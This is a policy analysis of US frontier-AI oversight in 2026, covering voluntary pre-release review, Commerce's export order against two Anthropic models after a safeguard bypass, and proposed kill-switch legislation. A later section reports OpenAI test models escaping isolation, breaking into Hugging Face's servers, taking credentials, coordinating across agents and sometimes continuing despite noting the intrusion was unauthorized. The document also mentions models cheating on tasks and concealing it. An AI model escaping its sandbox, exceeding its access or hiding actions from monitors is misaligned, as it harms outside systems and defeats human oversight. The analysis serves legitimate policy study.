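The dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. In January, a reporter or a senator can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. But the commitments are still voluntary, carry no penalty for missing a deadline, and set no date by which an auditor must finish. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, give it little access until the summer, and still meet the deadline.

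### The case for keeping review voluntary

A voluntary system can start quickly. The administration wrote its framework in 60 days, and the public stage of the GPT-5.6 review took less than two weeks. That is close to the two or three weeks of testing that Ball and Frazier expected developers to accept when they argued earlier against a new law. Congress would probably need much longer to pass a statute, and an agency would then need more time to write rules and hire staff.

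Testers also depend on the developer's help. OpenAI, for example, sent engineers to Washington during the GPT-5.6 review. A developer that handed over a model only because a statute required it might do no more than the legal minimum. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies taking part may also face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. A company that does not trust the government with the answers can leave a voluntary process more easily than a mandatory one.

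The best reason to be cautious about a statute may be the risk of losing flexibility. The NSA can move its threshold whenever models or attacks change, while Congress might write in a fixed number, such as the 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's 2023 order. De Mooy explains that such a number becomes less useful because developers can keep a training run just below it, better methods achieve the same results with less computation, and further training can add dangerous abilities at little cost. Still, Congress could avoid this problem by letting an agency update the threshold.

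Frazier and Rozenshtein support early access but accept that participating companies will launch later than rivals that do not take part. One could reasonably think the security gain is too small to justify slowing American developers. Frazier and Rozenshtein also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. A 90-day review could have left all six waiting at CAISI at once.

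This last argument supports short reviews more clearly than voluntary ones. A voluntary system delays careful companies, which gives their less careful rivals an advantage. A rule that applied to every American developer would remove that advantage, but it would not slow Chinese developers.

### The gaps in the voluntary system

The Congressional Research Service lists several ways the June order could fall short, beginning with major developers declining to take part. The leading companies have cooperated so far, and Google said in July that it too had given the government early access to a new model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. This is encouraging, but these companies sell to the government, want its goodwill and saw what happened to Anthropic. A newer company with a strong model and no federal business would have less reason to volunteer and may never have seen the framework.

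The criteria for a covered model could also be too narrow. The order considers only cyber capabilities, and the reported exclusion of open models would narrow the framework further. De Mooy adds that the framework reviews one model at a time, while some dangers come from several AI agents working together, sharing data and using one another's tools. A model that seems safe when tested alone might be part of an unsafe system.

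Thirty days may also be too short for testers to find a danger. The order gives no reason for the figure, which falls between the 90 days in the draft and the 14 that companies wanted. NIST's testers called their 2024 findings preliminary partly because they had little time, and the models they now receive can do far more. The government can ask for longer, but a developer that has already given testers a month has good grounds to refuse.

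Finally, the order provides no new money. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates their repair, but the Treasury did not specifically request funds for it in the 2027 budget. The resources for benchmarking are also unclear. Funding affects security as well as speed, because officials will be collecting details of powerful models and unrepaired flaws. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may target the federal systems that hold this information.

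More money and a published framework would deal with some of these problems, but neither would make the process last. Trump or his successor could revoke Executive Order 14409 as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. The White House could also change the unpublished framework without the public noticing. The accord is weaker still, because a company can stop complying without breaking any law.

Some people see this as an advantage because a president can quickly drop a review process that proves harmful or useless, while a bad statute may stay in force for decades. Frazier and Rozenshtein disagree, citing the canceled signing in May. They argue that if a few phone calls can decide whether the government reviews AI models at all, only Congress can make the policy stable. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with public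 disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overturn the decision.

The next president could revoke the order, which would end the voluntary review, along with its 30-day limit and the promise not to create a licensing system. The government would still have power over developers through the export-control law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic.

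## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

Ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary review, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control law to force two of Anthropic's frontier models offline. The government had never used that law to control access to an AI model, and lawyers disagree about whether the law allows this.

### From launch to restoration

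On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and passed questions about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for defenders. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald).

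Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

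Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a license before giving either model to any "foreign person", abroad or in the United States, according to the text in News Times (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

The letter did not bar Americans from using the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

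Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On June 26, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

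On June 30, 18 days after imposing the controls, he lifted them completely. The letter quoted by Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, removed the license requirement for every export of both models, although S&P Global (2026) describes the reversal as partial. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, but Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of American organizations. It was still coordinating with the government about its other partners, even though it no longer needed a license to serve them.

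Under Lutnick's conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with officials on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Commerce could bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research.

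The rules that Lutnick cited don't authorize officials to test a model or order changes to one. Officials still got a change to Fable 5 and a promise of access to later models, because they could keep the two models offline until the company satisfied them.

### The dispute over the danger

The two sides disagreed about whether the bypass mattered. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that it revealed a few minor flaws, and that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones. In one case Fable 5 also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested, including some of its own much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

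Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter supporting its position, and the government did not publish evidence against it. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The officials may still have been right to worry, since strong safeguards can have a serious flaw. But if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, shutting down Fable 5 did little to limit what attackers could do.

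*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two tests a government could apply. It could act only when a model gives an adversary something other models do not already provide, or whenever a model has a dangerous capability, however common. The first test spares companies pointless restrictions, but it requires officials to know what every rival model can do. The second is easier to administer and lets officials act before a capability spreads, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. Lutnick's letter did not make clear which test Commerce was using, so other developers could not tell whether their own models would pass.

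The second test would be especially hard to meet if it required safeguards that nobody can break. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no developer can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak. It argued that applying such a standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) agrees that perfect resistance is out of reach and suggests that governments aim to make misuse expensive instead.

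### What counts as an export

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) in 2018 to control goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export statutes, it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies ECRA through the Export Administration Regulations.

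Suppose an American company makes a machine with military uses. It exports the machine when it ships one to Canada, and it exports technology when it emails the technical drawings there. The regulations also deem it an export to Canada if the company shows the drawings to a Canadian engineer visiting its factory in Ohio, because she can take home what she has learned. This is called a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with certain protected status, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*.

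The company makes a deemed export only if it "releases" something. A release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals controlled technology, or when people exchange that technology in speech or writing, according to the rule in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*. Deemed exports can involve source code, the instructions that programmers write and can read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*. The company may therefore need a license to show the visiting engineer a program's source code, but not to give her a working copy in Ohio.

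Many exports need no license. A company usually needs one because BIS has put the item on a control list, or because of who will receive it and how they will use it. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have put the weights of some advanced models on the list. The Trump administration did not enforce the rule, and announced that May that it would rescind it. So Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were not on the list when Anthropic launched them.

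An is-informed letter lets BIS act without changing the list. The letter tells one company, usually in private, that it now needs a license for particular exports. BIS does not have to publish a proposed rule or wait for comments, and the requirement takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and has sometimes followed them with public rules. The June letter was new in how much it covered. It applied to every foreigner in the world, whereas BIS had usually used such letters for sales to particular customers.

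### Whether using a model is an export

Anthropic keeps the weights of its models on its own servers. When someone in Toronto types a question, Anthropic's computers run the model and return an answer, so the user never receives the model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the model is probably not a release, because the user sees no weights, source code or description of how Anthropic built it. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Companies have also long relied on opinions BIS published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under those opinions, using software over the internet was not an export if the customer received no technology or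 source code.

Commerce's best answer may be "distillation", in which someone puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains a new model on the replies. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities this way without seeing its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, and government lawyers would surely cite that accusation. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which a skilled engineer can sometimes do, though the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is persuasive for users inside the United States but less helpful for users abroad, because the exclusion appears only in the rule on deemed exports.

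Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the government's authority at least plausible. He separates three things Commerce might have tried to control. The first is the weights, which fit the regulations best because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees who worked with the weights, not ordinary users, and some of those employees might be needed to repair the flaw.

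The second is dangerous answers. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. An answer explaining how to build such equipment might count as technology, and the user would clearly have received it. The third is any use of the model. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model remotely is an export, so he thinks Commerce would have to defend a total ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block dangerous answers.

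He wrote this on June 15, before Bloomberg published the letter. The published text made the argument about answers harder to use, because Lutnick put the license requirement on the two models themselves and didn't name any category of answer or any controlled item that the answers might help someone build. Commerce chose the version with the least legal support, though it might have had good authority for a narrower order, such as one covering the weights and detailed help with cyberattacks.

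A bill in Congress adds to the doubt, because it would extend ECRA to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The House passed the bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, said that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, 2026). The Senate had not passed the bill when Lutnick sent his letter.

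A court would not treat a House vote in 2026 as proof of what Congress meant in 2018. Supporters could also say the bill only confirms a power BIS already has. Even so, 369 members voted to grant that power five months before Commerce acted as if it already had it, which is awkward for the department.

The bill's supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips through cloud services. But if the Senate passes it, BIS could have a much stronger claim to control foreign use of frontier models. A bill about chips might then give officials much of the power to stop a model, without Congress debating when they should use that power.

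### The two grounds in the letter

Even if using a model is an export, Commerce needed authority to require a license for it. Lutnick cited two provisions, which cover emerging technology and foreign military intelligence. A Just Security article, written without access to the letter, had predicted that he would rely on the power to control exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction.

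The first provision was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, a part of ECRA that requires the commerce secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Congress allowed interim controls and gave the example of "informing a person that a license is required for export". An is-informed letter does exactly this, so the form of the order has a strong legal basis.

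Section 4817 gives the secretary this power only over technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires the president to lead a regular process, with the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, to decide which technologies qualify. The process must include public notice and comment. Unless officials had already identified models like Fable 5 in this way, the section's wording does not support the letter.

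Commerce could reply that interim controls would be useless if they had to wait for public comments. This argument has some merit, since new technology can spread within days. But "interim" can also describe a control that applies from when officials identify a technology until they publish a full rule, and that reading fits the sentence better.

When the secretary sets the level of control, section 4817 also requires him to consider which countries already face restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. A rule that treats a programmer in Canada like an intelligence officer in China is hard to reconcile with that requirement. The section forbids him to control anything covered by the exemptions in IEEPA, the emergency-powers law, and one of those exemptions protects "informational materials". Congress therefore wrote that limit into this part of ECRA, although the Harvard essay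 treats it as a limit on IEEPA that the export regulations lack. The essay may be right about the regulations in general. Legion, an Anthropic customer that sued over the order, argues that the model and its answers are informational materials, a claim that overlaps with free speech objections to the control of software.

The second provision was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports if there is an "unacceptable risk" that they will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. These include China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. This provision does not depend on the process in section 4817.

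Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises technology companies, thinks the public reports about the models' hacking abilities give some factual basis for finding such a risk. It is harder to explain how a risk from a few countries could justify requiring a license for every country. Commerce might argue that a Chinese officer could open an account through a front company in Germany without Anthropic noticing. Online services do have this problem, and export law has long recognized "diversion", in which a buyer passes an item on to someone who could not have bought it directly.

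But the order did not restrict Americans, and an officer who could pose as a German could also pose as an American. The regulation also refers to "specific exports", a term that poorly describes every use by every foreigner. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this basis.

Anthropic also could not realistically rely on licenses to keep selling the models. Officials review applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, and Anthropic would have had to overcome it for each foreign customer, so the requirement worked as a ban.

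Anthropic might have had another defense, because the regulations exempt software that a company has already made widely available. The Harvard essay calls this defense plausible. However, Anthropic would have difficulty arguing both that it had published Fable 5 to the world and that its users never received it.

### How courts and Congress responded

Anthropic objected to the order but complied with it. Legion, a startup that makes litigation software and was building Fable 5 into its products, brought the first known legal challenge. It sued the government in Washington on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The order affected Legion directly because it employs developers in Canada. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported Legion's argument that no export classification covers a cloud-hosted model.

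A company in this position has less recourse in court than usual. Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge overturn a decision as arbitrary or poorly explained. U.S. Code's *§4821. Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most decisions under ECRA from that act, including its sections on judicial review. A challenger therefore has to make a harder argument, such as that Commerce exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution.

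The exemption may also help the government defend its reading of the statute. Because *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, government lawyers could argue that the ruling does not bind courts in export cases, where much of that act does not apply. They could also argue that a judge has nothing left to decide, since Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

On June 18, Democratic Representatives Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence showed a risk of use by foreign military intelligence, who had tested the model, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had judged them all by the same standard. They also asked when officials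 had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, what the company would have to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide.

A developer would need answers to most of these questions to be confident it was obeying the law. A licensing statute would normally provide those answers in advance. Here, four members of Congress had to ask for them six days after the shutdown, in a letter that Lutnick had no legal duty to answer.

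The members asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public process that section 4817 requires. They cited the wrong subsection, but the requirement exists. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. He explained that the departments of State, Defense and Energy review export license applications, but that BIS does not necessarily consult them in the same way before it sends an is-informed letter.

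This is a reasonable defense of the military-intelligence ground, because section 744.22 does not mention other departments. It does not work for section 4817, where Congress made an interagency process the first step.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, adding that Commerce had evaluated the risks itself. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI publishes no standard linking test results to restrictions, as Hoefer notes, so Congress could not check whether CAISI's findings justified the order.

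The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), issued on July 31 and updated in October, gave members of Congress a wider set of options. Congress could investigate how far the Pentagon's authority over suppliers extends. It could pass laws on sensitive uses of AI, such as public surveillance, or adopt a general approach to regulation that balances safety, national security and innovation. It could also wait for the company and the government to reach an agreement or for further court action. MeriTalk, summarizing the July version, notes that senators had already proposed limits on military uses of AI.

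Waiting for the courts would do little to clarify export law, because Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government, filed in March, concern the Pentagon's actions and not the June order. According to the report, leaving the law unclear also does harm, since the sudden loss of both models reportedly led other countries to renew their efforts to depend less on American technology.

### The Pentagon dispute and the risk of retaliation

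The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic began over a contract in which the company wanted to rule out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a risk to the military's supply chain. He also barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27, a federal judge in California struck down one designation and the ban on contractors, finding that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's First and Fifth Amendment rights. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation under another statute, so the Pentagon can still keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems.

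This history led many people to suspect that the export order was a punishment. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. No other developer is known to have received such a letter in June, though Anthropic said rival models could do the same things. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models. The August ruling makes the suspicion more reasonable, because a judge found that one part of the administration had violated the company's constitutional rights only months earlier.

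There is also evidence against it. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. According to Sacks, Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing or withdrawing Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks, while the Pentagon was still fighting the company in court. Two weeks after the order, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure. These facts suggest officials had a real security concern, but they do not explain why only Anthropic received a binding order.

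An outsider cannot settle the question, and a court would find it difficult too, because Lutnick did not have to give detailed reasons or compare Fable 5 with other models. A statute could require officials to apply one published test to every developer and record each model's results. Officials could still hold grudges, but these would be much easier to detect.

### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress argues that the June order turned the voluntary review into a licensing system that Congress never approved. It says the system resulted from a combination of steps that together gave the president control over which models reach the public and when. The center fears that an administration could demand changes to what a model says about politics in exchange for allowing its release, though it does not claim that this has happened.

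Statements by administration officials support part of the argument. When Lutnick announced that Fable 5 could return, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's June order. That answer would give developers good reason to doubt that the path was optional.

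"Licensing" is still slightly too strong a word, because after June 2026 a developer could launch without asking anyone and risk a letter from Commerce. Commerce's power is closer to a power to stop a release, but with no published standard, deadline or ordinary appeal. The difference may be small for a cautious company, which would want informal approval before spending money on a launch.

The power also has a large gap, because it does not stop a developer from releasing a model only to Americans. In the water utility example, Commerce could send a letter before Monday's launch. If the developer could not tell its American customers from its foreign ones, it would have to stop the launch, as Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5. But the June order gave every developer a reason to check citizenship at sign-up. A developer that did so could launch in the United States on schedule, and an American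 criminal could then use the model against the utility.

Sacks defended the order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler defended it as the result of the government's own assessment and told the committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. The administration can fairly add that it acted within days, lifted the controls once it was satisfied, and had no better tool from Congress. Just Security, arguing from the other side, similarly says that unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI, Commerce may have only private orders to single companies.

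Some of the order's critics accept that officials need this kind of power. The Center for American Progress thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Only days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favoritism. The company repeated in its statement on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. These critics object to a power that depends on nationality and lets one official decide the standard.

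The administration's defense is strongest for the first few days, when officials had no other law ready to use and believed attackers might exploit the bypass. It is weaker for what came afterward. By July, Commerce had lifted the controls and had time to propose a public rule stating which capabilities would lead to a restriction, as Mayer Brown suggested it could. Kessler instead told Congress he expected the government to develop more rules for frontier releases, and that until then companies should look to the June order, which was supposed to be voluntary.

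## The July 2026 OpenAI hacking incident and the proposed shutdown powers

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated environment during a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident mainly involved a model that no customer had used, whereas the June export order, which Commerce had lifted three weeks earlier, concerned models that Anthropic already offered to customers. Two days after the disclosure, two members of the House introduced a bill to let the government order a model shut down.

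### What the models did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave them very difficult exercises and ran them without some of the safeguards in customers' versions to find the upper limit of their abilities. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found a way to get it and searched outside systems for the answers to the exercises. On July 11 they got into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Agents that should have been working separately left one another messages and divided up the work. Some carried on after noting in their reasoning that the intrusion was probably unauthorized, while others refused to take part.

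According to OpenAI (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release and has since deactivated and encrypted. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public on July 9 after the government's review, played a smaller part.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI did not learn that its own models were responsible until July 20, a day after a security alert. One of its teams had noticed some unauthorized activity in late May, but the people leading the security response in early July did not know its extent. OpenAI believes the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

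In its two accounts of the incident, OpenAI describes notifying Hugging Face and the maker of a flawed software product, but does not mention a report to any federal agency. Officials may have learned of the incident privately, but no federal law was written to require a developer to tell them. The public first learned of OpenAI's role from the company's own announcement.

There is no official count of similar incidents. By September, three developers (Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI) had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also disclosed that its models had used a few outside accounts during other tests, and that the same prototype had left its test environment on other occasions without entering another company's systems. Companies mostly choose what to disclose, so the true number of incidents could be much higher.

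### What an agency could have ordered

No agency had clear authority to make OpenAI switch off the prototype. CAISI could have offered advice, and BIS could have sent a survey under the Defense Production Act. The FTC might eventually have negotiated a settlement that required better security and outside audits.

Commerce could also have sent another export letter, this time covering the prototype's weights. But the letter would have restricted only OpenAI's foreign employees, so American employees could have kept running the tests.

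Criminal law was not much help either. Lawrence Chan, an independent AI researcher, points out that the hack would have been illegal if a human had done it. But federal hacking law mainly punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and OpenAI maintains that no human directed the models. A prosecutor would have to find someone at the company who knew enough to be guilty, and could do so only after the intrusion. The threat of prosecution or a lawsuit may still make developers more careful.

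### Models used only inside a company

The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 centers on models that developers plan to release. A developer may show the government a model that is still in development, but it has little reason to if it never plans to launch it. On June 26, AI agents in OpenAI's research environment gained administrator access to one of the company's internal software services. The agents were running on a different model from the one under review, GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released that day in a limited preview at the government's request.

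Internal use can also be riskier than public use because a company may run a model without the protections it gives customers. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during such tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, and 19 other organizations asked Senate leaders on September 16 to require independent evaluations. They wanted more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". The 2023 reporting rule came closer to this than the 2026 order does. It applied to the training run, whether or not the company planned a release, so officials might have learned from it that the prototype existed.

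Reviewing internal models would be more intrusive than reviewing products. Researchers change these models constantly and discard many of them, so a 30-day wait before each internal use would badly slow their work. Testing can also be dangerous, as this incident began during a test. A law that required developers to run more hacking tests with safeguards off, but set no rules for containing the models, could cause another escape. Requiring developers to report large internal models and serious incidents would burden them far less, though it would only give officials information.

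### The House bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, presented the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) as a response to the incident, but the draft on Lieu's website dates from July 13, eight days before OpenAI's announcement. That timing may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly.

It covers AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for example through a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions annually. OpenAI did not offer the prototype to anyone or earn anything from it. DHS could argue that OpenAI is covered because of ChatGPT and therefore has duties for all its large models, but the wording does not clearly support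 this.

Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users or suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

The same term determines when the government may act. A covered incident occurs when a model:

- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
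- hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test, so OpenAI could have claimed the exemption. DHS could reasonably have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exemption once a model affects a system outside the test, and by covering models that a company uses only internally.

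The secretary of homeland security would issue the order through the director of CISA, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom could veto it. The required action would have to be "proportionate" and could range from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then check that it had, by inspection if necessary.

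*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the secretary must find that a covered incident "has occurred". In the water utility example, the testers know before Monday's launch what the model can do, but only from a test, so DHS could not delay the launch. If a criminal later used the model against the utility, DHS might have to wait until the damage reached $100 million.

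The bill sets no time limit on an order and does not explain how one ends. A company that disobeyed an order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty would be more than 14 times its daily revenue from the model. Other violations would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill does not exempt these orders from the Administrative Procedure Act, so judges could consider whether an order was arbitrary. This is a clear improvement on export law. But the court would have no deadline, and the bill gives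 customers no right to appeal. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill doesn't say how soon.

### Senator Kennedy's bill

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a different approach in September. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

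The government would therefore issue no shutdown orders, so the bill would need no rules for triggering, limiting or appealing them. Without a penalty, a company could ignore the duty, and coverage of the Senate debate did not mention one. The bill avoids most of the dangers of letting officials order shutdowns, but it would have changed little in July. OpenAI was able to stop its models and began doing so once it noticed the problem, but it noticed too late.

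On September 16, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate act without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused, saying another study could cause more delay. The next day, Paul told reporters that regulating "an entire industry" in one day on the Senate floor made no sense, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), a Fox News story.

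Paul's objection about procedure had merit, and a narrow definition of "advanced" would answer his objection about doctors. Kennedy blamed his own party, telling Fox News there was "no appetite in my caucus" for a bill. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who thought Congress never acted until it had "a holy heck moment", which the July incident evidently had not been.

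### The case for an emergency power

An emergency power could save time when a company will not act. The models in the July incident went from finding Hugging Face credentials to controlling several groups of Hugging Face's servers in about two days. A developer might hesitate to shut down a profitable product while investigating, or might deny that its model was responsible. A court case or a new regulation would take too long.

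But the government would rarely be the fastest to respond. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A cabinet secretary who must consult two other officials is unlikely to act that quickly, so the shutdown power would mainly be useful against a company that refused to act or had not noticed the danger.

The legal argument for shutdown powers is stronger. Ted Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down a model (Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Without that authority, officials relied on a law about foreigners to take Anthropic's models offline in June. With a suitable statute, they could have ordered Anthropic to disable one capability for everyone and defended that order in court. The SAFE AI Act, a later draft bill, also provides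 for emergency halting orders.

### Objections and possible safeguards

Officials could act on a false alarm. Two of the four triggers in the House bill require only that a model hide something or pursue an unintended goal, even if it causes no harm. OpenAI acknowledges that current frontier models sometimes cheat on tasks in ways their developers did not intend. If a customer's coding assistant cheated and concealed it, the secretary could arguably declare a covered incident, and could probably find such a case at any large developer.

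Raising the threshold to actual deaths would make the power useless for prevention. A better trigger would be written evidence, checked by CAISI or another technical body, of a credible risk of serious harm. The bill already uses the phrase "credible risk" where it sets out what DHS should consider in writing its shutdown rules, but not in the clause on emergency orders. With this change, DHS could act before an attack and would have less excuse to act over a trivial fault.

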